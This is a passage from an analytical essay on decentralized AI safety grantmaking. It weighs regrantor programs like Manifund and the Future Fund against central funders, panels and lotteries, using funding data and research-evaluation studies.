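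Besiroglu was also one of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025. Another Manifund regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, put his own money into Mechanize. When Manifund introduced its animal welfare fund, it said he had nudged a friend to start the company. Abramovitch replied that the friend was already starting it and that he had put money in because it looked like a good investment. Chen thinks Mechanize is good for the world, or at least neutral.

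In the unilateralist's curse, everyone has the same goals and some people misjudge the facts. But if some regrantors welcome faster AI and others fear it, asking each to require a higher estimated benefit before making a grant won't resolve the disagreement. Donors who object to grants that could speed up AI would have to choose regrantors who agree with them, or ask the program to prohibit such grants.

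Epoch didn't need a rash regrantor to get funded either. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists about $13 million from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and March 2025, just before the dispute. Coefficient gave another $22.7 million in October 2026, so it evidently still thinks Epoch is worth supporting.

Policy work can backfire too. Becker gave $2,500 to Holly Elmore, who was organizing support for a moratorium on the most advanced AI, and he described her work as difficult to support with philanthropic funds. A campaign like this could win over the public, or it could make lawmakers less willing to listen to other AI safety groups. Manifund sees an advantage in regrantors being able to fund projects that Open Philanthropy avoided because of reputational risk. This makes sense if the risk was only to Open Philanthropy's reputation, but if the project could discredit the whole field, the regrantor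 may be making the mistake that the curse predicts.

Some projects produce information that could help someone cause harm. The WMDP benchmark, which Hendrycks supported as a regrantor, consists of questions related to dangerous knowledge. Researchers need such questions, but whoever publishes them has to make sure readers can't learn the dangerous material from them. The funder can't take the questions back once they are public. A funder can stop other grants more easily, for example by paying half at the start and the rest later, as Aschenbrenner did with his computing grant.

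A grant can also give influence to the wrong person. Kaufman gives the examples of funding outreach by someone who is combative and unconvincing, and supporting someone who would publish dangerous information without consulting others. Linch's cases include credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data and mistreatment of people at work. These problems rarely show up in a proposal, so a regrantor who knows the applicant may spot them sooner than a foundation would, but one who is the applicant's friend may also be slower to believe them.

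### Screening and vetoes in practice

The Future Fund's staff blocked some regrants that looked harmful or otherwise inappropriate. By June 2022 there hadn't been many such regrants, a result Beckstead and colleagues rated "better than expected". They didn't describe any of the blocked regrants.

The earlier model shows roughly how much a single check might help. Suppose any one of ten regrantors can propose the bad project, and one staff member then judges it independently and just as accurately as they do. If the staff member blocks everything with a negative estimate, the bad project's chance of funding falls from 82% to 13%, but the good project's chance also falls, from almost 100% to 84%. If the staff member mostly defers to regrantors and blocks only projects with an estimate below −1, the good project gets funded 98% of the time and the bad one 41%.

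The small number of alarming proposals is encouraging but weak evidence that the regrants were harmless. The fund's staff had chosen the regrantors and may have shared their blind spots, and most of the work had barely begun. A fifth of the money, roughly $6 million, went to grants that the staff might not have made without deferring to a regrantor. One person's enthusiasm mattered most for these grants, and no public review shows how they turned out.

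Manifund can veto any regrant too, but there seems to be no public example of it doing so because of possible harm. It refused two at the end of 2023 because the money had run out. Manifund gives donors no veto over the grants made by a regrantor they support. It says the extra coordination would be burdensome without meaningfully improving the grants. If every donor had a veto, the most nervous one could block a grant that all the others supported.

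Manifund relies more on openness. Anyone can comment on a proposal, and Becker deliberately posted critical questions about other people's projects. But the money can arrive within a week of a regrantor's recommendation, which leaves critics little time. Public discussion also works badly for dangerous information, because explaining the danger can spread the information. Chen would publish almost everything about grants, with a possible exception for information such as how to build a bomb. Manifund sends sensitive proposals elsewhere, so established funders handle some of the riskiest projects.

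Another safeguard is to ask whether anyone else has already turned the project down. Linch reports that several donors funded projects because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would fund them too, but more slowly. The fund had already rejected some of them. Becker believed that Open Philanthropy had, in a complicated way, passed on two of the groups he supported. That decision was worth knowing about whether or not he was right to fund them.

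In August 2023, Chen said Manifund had checked with the Long-Term Future Fund or Lightspeed on about two of its roughly 20 grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them. Linch's examples persuaded him to check a bit more often. He thought checking was worthwhile for grants above about $50,000, but that for smaller ones the interruptions and delays could outweigh the benefit. The Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had already been discussing applications with each other for about a year, though privacy rules made this hard for most applications.

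A reader using the name Yellow worried about private channels between funders. If one reviewer's acquaintance thinks an applicant's research is weak, and every other funder hears about it, that single opinion could shut the applicant out everywhere, and the applicant might never learn why. Linch wanted funders to share the results of character investigations and outside experts' opinions, but not the mere fact that one fund had judged a proposal below its standard. That seems sensible, because new evidence improves everyone's judgment, while passing on verdicts makes funders repeat each other's errors.

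In a comment on Manifund's launch announcement, Gooen suggested hiring one person to gather information about applicants for all the regrantors. Each regrantor could still decide alone, but wouldn't have to discover the same problems separately.

Grantmakers can also be too cautious. Linch once wanted to look further into an applicant's history because of a few minor warning signs, then learned that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. None of Linch's worries came true. The quicker funder was right in this case, which is one of the few where the public can compare a cautious funder with a quick one.

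Grants that someone later judged harmful are harder to find. In 2023 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund hadn't tracked them well enough to name its ten worst, though it was working on this. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* says that almost all of its author's well-informed friends regret their past donations, but because they now know of much better opportunities, not because the donations did damage.

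Without such records, people have to guess how much caution is justified. Chen compares AI safety grants to early investments in startups, where one Facebook makes up for 99 failures. Kaufman objects that an investor can lose only the money, while a grant can do much more harm than it cost. Chen accepts this but thinks the best projects are much better than the worst are bad. He imagines 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest have no effect. Funding them all produces a net 600 units of good. Screening out the four harmful projects would do better only if the best project had more than a 60% chance of passing the screen.

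With two projects worth +1,000 each and three worth −1,000 each, funding everything would do 1,000 units of net harm, so funding nothing would be better. Chen prefers the first picture partly because of personal experience: Manifold looked "pretty sketchy" when it first sought money, and at least two programs turned it down. That shows a good project can look bad at the start, but it isn't evidence of how much damage the worst projects do.

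A regrantor doesn't have to consult others before every grant. They can reasonably decide alone whether to give a student $5,000 to spend a summer studying AI safety, because the worst outcome is probably that the money is wasted. But if the student wants the money to publish a new way around AI models' safeguards, the regrantor should first ask a few people who would have good reason to say no.

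## Whether decentralized grantmakers choose better grants

Supporters of regranting say many people with local knowledge will choose better grants than a few central funders. In 2022, the Future Fund compared its regrants with its other grants, and Manifund argues that one grant from 2023 has already justified its whole program. Public research agencies have data on many more grants, but in other fields.

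### What counts as a better grant

A grantmaker can look good by one measure and bad by another. If a foundation spends 100 hours on a $1 million grant to an established lab, and a regrantor spends five hours on a $20,000 grant to a student, the regrantor has spent less time per grant but more time per dollar.

| | Foundation's grant | Regrantor's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Good done | 100 units | 1.5 units |
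| Good per $100,000 | 10 units | 7.5 units |
| Good per hour of the grantmaker's time | 1 unit | 0.3 units |
| Chance that another funder would have paid | 80% | 20% |
| Good per $100,000 that would not have happened otherwise | 2 units | 6 units |

The foundation does better per dollar and per hour. But the regrantor's money makes more difference, because someone else would probably have funded the lab, while hardly anyone else knew the student. The last row slightly understates the foundation's effect, because the funder that would otherwise have paid the $1 million can spend it on something else.

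A fair comparison would match regrants with central grants of similar size, on the same subject and from the same year, including those that failed. People with no stake in the answer would judge the results several years later, ideally without knowing who had funded each project. They would also need to count the time everyone spent and find out what happened to the projects each funder turned down. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI safety grants close to this.

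### The Future Fund's three channels

The Future Fund gave money through regrantors, through an open call for applications, and through its own staff. By mid-June 2022 the totals looked like this:

| Channel | Grants and investments | Total | Average | Number in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 60 |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $380,000 | 15 |
| Staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 1 |

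Beckstead and colleagues were most excited about regranting. Most of the regrants were new to them, and they thought the projects were about as good as those they had funded in other ways. They had expected that the best projects their own staff found would mostly get funded anyway, and they saw nothing to change their minds. If they were right, the staff's own grantmaking, which accounted for more than half of the spending, may have made the least difference per dollar.

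The staff estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, but they hadn't known about most of the projects, so the share that would have been funded anyway could be lower. The estimate is also very weak evidence about the small grants, because the 11 largest regrants accounted for $23 million of the $31 million. If the staff liked all 11, they needed to like only about a fifth of the rest, by value, to reach 80%. They could have disliked all 110 grants under $50,000, which totaled $2 million.

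The estimate that most regrants were new to the staff seems to be based on the number of grants, not the dollars given, so small grants dominate it. The two estimates may therefore describe mostly different grants. For example, the regrantors could have found many unfamiliar students while giving most of their money to organizations the staff already knew and liked.

Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. The average regrant was also about half the size of the average open-call grant, so staff spent less than a quarter as long on each regrant. A reader, Dominik Peters, asked whether the fund's estimates of value for time included the hours regrantors had spent, and nobody from the fund answered him in the thread.

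The regrantors' own hours could cancel regranting's advantage in time per dollar. Suppose the open call took 2,000 hours of staff time. At half the time per dollar, regranting would have taken about 1,200 hours. The advantage would disappear if the roughly 50 active regrantors spent an average of only 24 hours each, which adds another 1,200 hours.

But Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Peters that the open call had presumably taken much more of the applicants' time. It drew over 1,700 applications, and the fund rejected 96% of them. If each application took three hours, applicants spent more than 5,000 hours in total. Regranting probably still does better if everyone's time counts equally, though Cotton-Barratt thought an applicant's hour should not count the same as a grantmaker's.

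The fund was also judging its own work, since the people who rated the regrants had designed the program and picked the regrantors. They mostly rated each channel against their expectations for it, so a channel could get a good rating because they had expected little.

The fund had hoped its open call would attract founders from outside effective altruism, but was disappointed when most of the interesting applications came from people already in the movement or already working on the fund's priorities. One reader pointed out that the call had lasted only three weeks, little time for someone with a full-time job to plan a new organization. Another, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, first heard of the fund in mid-April, after applications had closed.

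The oldest regrants were less than four months old. Beckstead and colleagues said it was too early to judge the new projects, and they were working on a standard way to estimate the cost-effectiveness of all their grants. The fund collapsed before publishing any of these estimates.

### The grant that repaid the program

Manifund (2026) makes the bolder claim that the $143,000 its regrantors gave Timaeus in 2023 has already made up for the cost of the whole program. It credits Timaeus with $32 million, a fifth of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, which Timaeus merged into. That implies a 53-fold return, which would make the regrantors' stake worth $7.6 million, more than the program's $5.2 million budget.

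Most of the other money Timaeus raised in 2023 came from a $455,000 Survival and Flourishing Fund grant, made a few months after the regrants. Manifund's calculation treats all of a year's donations as a single round, so it gives this grant the same 53-fold growth, to about $24 million. The calculation therefore can't show that regrantors choose better than panels, because it gives a panel advising one wealthy donor exactly the same return per dollar as the regrantors.

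The regrantors do deserve credit for funding Timaeus first. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, told Manifund that the regrants were the first money the group received for research and let it start months earlier. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have funded Timaeus anyway, the regrantors' contribution was that earlier start. If a year's delay would have reduced Timaeus's value by a fifth, starting three months earlier would be worth about 5% of $32 million, or $1.6 million. That is 11 times what the regrantors gave, but less than a third of the program's budget. They deserve more credit if the larger grant came only because Timaeus had already shown some progress.

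Only $108 million of Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution is a base grant, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Counting only the base grant lowers the regrantors' stake to $5.15 million, just below the program's budget.

| Assumption | Value of the regrantors' $143,000 |
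|---|---|
| Manifund's figures | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus deserves half the credit for Resolution | $19.1 million |
| Only the $108 million base counts | $5.15 million |
| Timaeus sells 20% of itself in each of the next three years | $3.9 million |
| Timaeus deserves a tenth of the credit | $3.8 million |
| The last three assumptions together | $1.3 million |

Even $1.3 million would be nine times the original grants. But Manifund chose Timaeus as an example after seeing how it turned out, and suggests it may be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. Suppose every small AI safety project has a 1% chance of becoming a huge success, no matter who funds it. A program that supports 201 projects, as Manifund's regrantors have, would then have an 87% chance of backing at least one huge success, even if it chose projects at random.

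Central funders have also backed successful projects early. Coefficient Giving supported MATS when it was still a students' side project, and Manifund says the first donation to MATS was worth orders of magnitude more than an ordinary donation to it today. Finding out who chooses better would require repeating the Timaeus calculation for all of Manifund's 2023 regrants and all the AI safety grants that the central funders made that year.

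Even then, the comparison would favor projects that central funders like. If those funders share blind spots, as critics say, no central funder will ever support some of the best regrants, and this measure would count those regrants as failures.

### How often regrantors were first

Later fundraising can at least show whether regrantors find projects before central funders do. Manifund's list of early successes includes several projects that they found first. Regrantors were the first outside funders of Neuronpedia and ChinaTalk, as well as Timaeus. Neuronpedia later received grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and ChinaTalk from Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving. Macroscopic and Longview have since funded Rob Long's Eleos.

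Regrantors funded Apollo Research after central funders did. Manifund guesses that Apollo raised about $20 million by selling shares in 2026, which it says would imply a tenfold return on the regrants. The central funders gave earlier, so their return should be at least as high.

Nobody seems to have checked how many of the other projects already had a funder. Manifund's totals do limit how many regrants could have been a project's first funding. Regrantors have made 331 grants to 201 projects, so at least 130 grants, or 39%, went to a project that another regrant had already supported. Some of these grants came within days of each other, when several regrantors backed the same proposal.

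The regrantors' comments from the 2025 cycle give evidence on both sides. Neel Nanda paid for most of *Asterisk*'s blogging fellowship because he thought existing funders had missed it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, had meant to support individuals studying whether AI systems scheme, but gave about half of his remaining budget to Lightcone, one of the best-known organizations in the field. Joel Becker said that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of the Sydney group Lyptus. A foundation could have asked the same colleagues, but it might not have known to ask them.

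### Letting one expert decide

The closest outside evidence comes from ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy research. Outside experts score each proposal, but a program director decides which to recommend and can ignore the scores. The agency's head nearly always accepts the director's recommendations. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) covers 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the directors selected 31%.

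To see how much difference the directors made, Goldstein and Kearney worked out which projects would have been funded on scores alone. For example, one program for electric car batteries received 74 proposals and funded nine, so a strict ranking would have funded the nine with the highest average scores. Of the 165 finished projects in the study, 55% had scored too low to be funded this way. They call these projects "promoted".

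Directors preferred proposals that at least one reviewer rated very highly, even if another reviewer gave them a bad score. They also favored proposals that reviewers had called "creative" over others with the same average score.

The promoted projects did about as well as the rest. They were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, 2.6 points more likely to lead to a patent application and 3.1 points more likely to make commercial progress, such as attracting private investment. All three differences were well within the range of chance, but that range was wide because there were only 165 projects. For patents, the true difference could plausibly have been 20 points or more in either direction.

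Projects that had received an especially low score from at least one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. This may be a coincidence, since it was one of two clear differences among 15 comparisons, but it is what we would expect if critics sometimes notice real problems.

Goldstein and Kearney couldn't observe how the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have performed. If those would have done much better than the funded projects, the directors chose badly, and the study would not have detected it. Most of the projects were also too recent to have changed the energy industry, which was the point of funding them.

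ARPA-E's directors resemble regrantors in that they are experts who hold the job for a few years and have no long grantmaking career to protect. But they work full-time, read several outside reviews of each proposal and manage the projects afterwards. The study suggests that a well-informed expert can overrule a panel without obvious harm to short-term results. A regrantor with five hours a month and no reviews is in a weaker position to do this.

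Giving people discretion also doesn't guarantee that they will use it. The US National Science Foundation once let its staff spend up to 5% of its budget on small exploratory grants with less bureaucracy. Evaluators judged the grants highly successful at producing important research, but according to the Good Science Project, staff spent only about 0.6% of the budget on them. Many of the Future Fund's regrantors were similarly inactive.

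### One enthusiast against the average

A regrantor can fund a project that nobody else likes. Some research funders allow this too, by giving each reviewer a "golden ticket" that guarantees money for one proposal. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has done so since 2017. The theory is that one enthusiastic reviewer may have noticed a merit that the panel's average score hides.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. The conference publishes every reviewer's score, and rejected papers often appear elsewhere, so Wang could see how often other researchers later cited them. Wang then imagined each year's conference with 10% more places and compared several ways to fill them.

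| How to choose among the rejected papers | Average citation rank, compared with a lottery |
|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 percentile points higher |
| Highest score from any one reviewer | 5.6 points higher |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | 1.9 points higher, within the range of chance |
| One reviewer much keener than the others | 1.1 points lower, within the range of chance |

The last method selected papers whose best score was far above their second-best, after adjusting for the average score. It did no better than choosing at random. A high score from one reviewer was a good sign mainly because papers with a high score also tended to have a high average. When Wang compared 698 pairs of papers with identical averages, those that at least one reviewer had considered good enough to accept ranked only 0.17 percentile points higher.

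This fits the unilateralist's curse and counts against the idea that committees routinely reject excellent work that one member recognizes. But Wang looked at scores, and no reviewer in the data had a real ticket to use. A reviewer with only one ticket might save it for a case where they know something a score can't express. A regrantor who has worked with an applicant for a year also knows far more than a reviewer reading a stranger's paper.

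Another problem is that Wang measured average citations, while hits-based giving depends on rare, very large successes. A method could produce ordinary results on average and still find more of the exceptional papers. Wang also could not find citation records for about 30% of the rejected papers.

### How well panels predict results

Regrantors might still do better than panels if panels are bad at predicting which grants will succeed. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) examined 102,740 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, all with scores in the top fifth. The scores explained only about 1% of the variation in how often the resulting work was cited. If you took one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited one had the better score about 54% of the time, compared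 with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

An earlier analysis of a larger set of these grants, including some with much worse scores, found that grants with better scores tended to get more citations. Fang and colleagues agree that panels can tell strong proposals from weak ones, but argue that they can't rank the strong ones, and that most funding decisions are now between strong proposals.

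Studies like this also tend to understate how well panels choose, because they include only funded grants and leave out the hopeless proposals that panels rejected. Wang's data on rejected papers avoid part of this problem, and in those data the average score was the most useful guide.

Panels also disagree with each other. Wang cites an analysis of 620 Australian grants that found 59% would sometimes have lost their funding if the funder had drawn different reviewers. Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, reports that when two Dutch panels saw the same proposals, they agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance.

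Panels may also be biased against new ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues asked 142 professors at a medical research university to evaluate 150 proposals, about 15 each. A proposal dropped about 4.5 percentile points in the rankings for every standard deviation of added novelty. The professors rated the proposals individually, so replacing a committee with regrantors wouldn't remove this bias unless the regrantors thought differently from the funder's usual reviewers.

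Another natural experiment bears on Manifund's argument that a part-timer's first $100,000 does more good than a professional's last. In 2009 the US economic stimulus gave the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute extra money, and it funded 165 projects that had scored below its usual cutoff. Wang reports that these produced about as many citations per dollar as 458 projects above the cutoff. If AI safety funding works the same way, a professional's last grants are nearly as good as their average ones, and a regrantor's best leads have to be better than an ordinary professional grant to do more good.

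AI safety may be different. Applicants for these medical grants were mostly established scientists with years of publications, and universities had already screened them. AI safety funders get applications from students, new organizations and people changing careers. The gap between the best and worst of these applicants is probably wider, so a grantmaker's good or bad judgment would make more difference.

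### Drawing lots

If nobody can rank the good proposals, a funder could choose among them at random. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists several funders that do this, including the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand. Reviewers remove the proposals that aren't good enough, and a lottery picks from the rest. The paper criticizes this method because it can fund one proposal while rejecting a clearly better one.

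The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery to award its small research grants since 2022. About 60% of applicants pass a quality check and enter the draw. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications have risen by about 70%. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%, and to Black researchers from 2% to 3%. Grants also went to some universities that had rarely or never received them.

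The share of applicants who were Asian or Black rose by similar amounts, so a large part of the change came from who applied. People who expect a committee to overlook them may be more willing to enter a lottery. This might be useful to AI safety funders who worry about hearing only from people in the San Francisco Bay Area, even if they dislike choosing grants at random.

The Academy doesn't yet know whether the research is better or worse. Its grants last up to two years, so the first three years of the trial were too short to tell, and the Academy has extended the trial to 2028.

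### Tests of regranting

A lottery also makes it easier to measure what a grant achieves, because the winners and losers started out alike. Parker Whitfill suggested for this reason that the Future Fund approve some proposals at random. The losers could look for money elsewhere, so the difference between the groups would show how much the grant added to what applicants would have done without it. Comparing regrantors with a central funder this way would require both to approve some of their own proposals at random.

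Whitfill's second test compares projects on either side of a funding cutoff. If the ARM Fund's cutoff was an average score of 2.5, for example, a project that scored 2.6 was probably no better than one that scored 2.4, so any large difference in what happened later would be due to the money. This would measure how much good a central fund does with the grants that barely pass its cutoff. Testing Manifund's argument also requires a similar measurement for regrantors, which this method can't provide because they don't score projects or have a shared cutoff.

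The third test borrows a method from economists who study courts. Courts often assign cases to judges at random, so if one judge's defendants do better afterwards, the judge's decisions are a likely reason. A regranting program could assign applications to regrantors at random and see whose choices turned out best. But this would leave out the projects regrantors find for themselves, and finding those projects is supposed to be their main advantage.

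All of these tests need more grants than most programs make. If 2% of a central funder's small grants became major successes and 4% of regrantors' grants did, a researcher would need about 1,100 grants from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Manifund's regrantors have made 331 in three years. A more common outcome, such as whether grantees still work in AI safety two years later, would be easier to study, though it wouldn't measure how good their work is. If 30% of one group's grantees and 45% of the other's were still in the field, about 160 grants from each would be enough.

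Funders may not welcome the results either. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes two psychologists, Hal Arkes and Robyn Dawes, who sat on a committee that reviewed how the National Institutes of Health assessed applications in 1995. Their experiment showed that reviewers were more consistent when they scored each proposal on several criteria instead of giving one overall score, and the agency's officials reacted with intense hostility.

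None of Whitfill's tests seems to have produced a published result for AI safety grants. The Future Fund came closest, because it chose partly at random who got a budget. It never published a comparison of the people who got budgets with those who didn't, and outsiders can't make one because the names are secret. Former staff who still have the list could compare the projects that got their money before November 2022, which have now had four years to succeed or fail.
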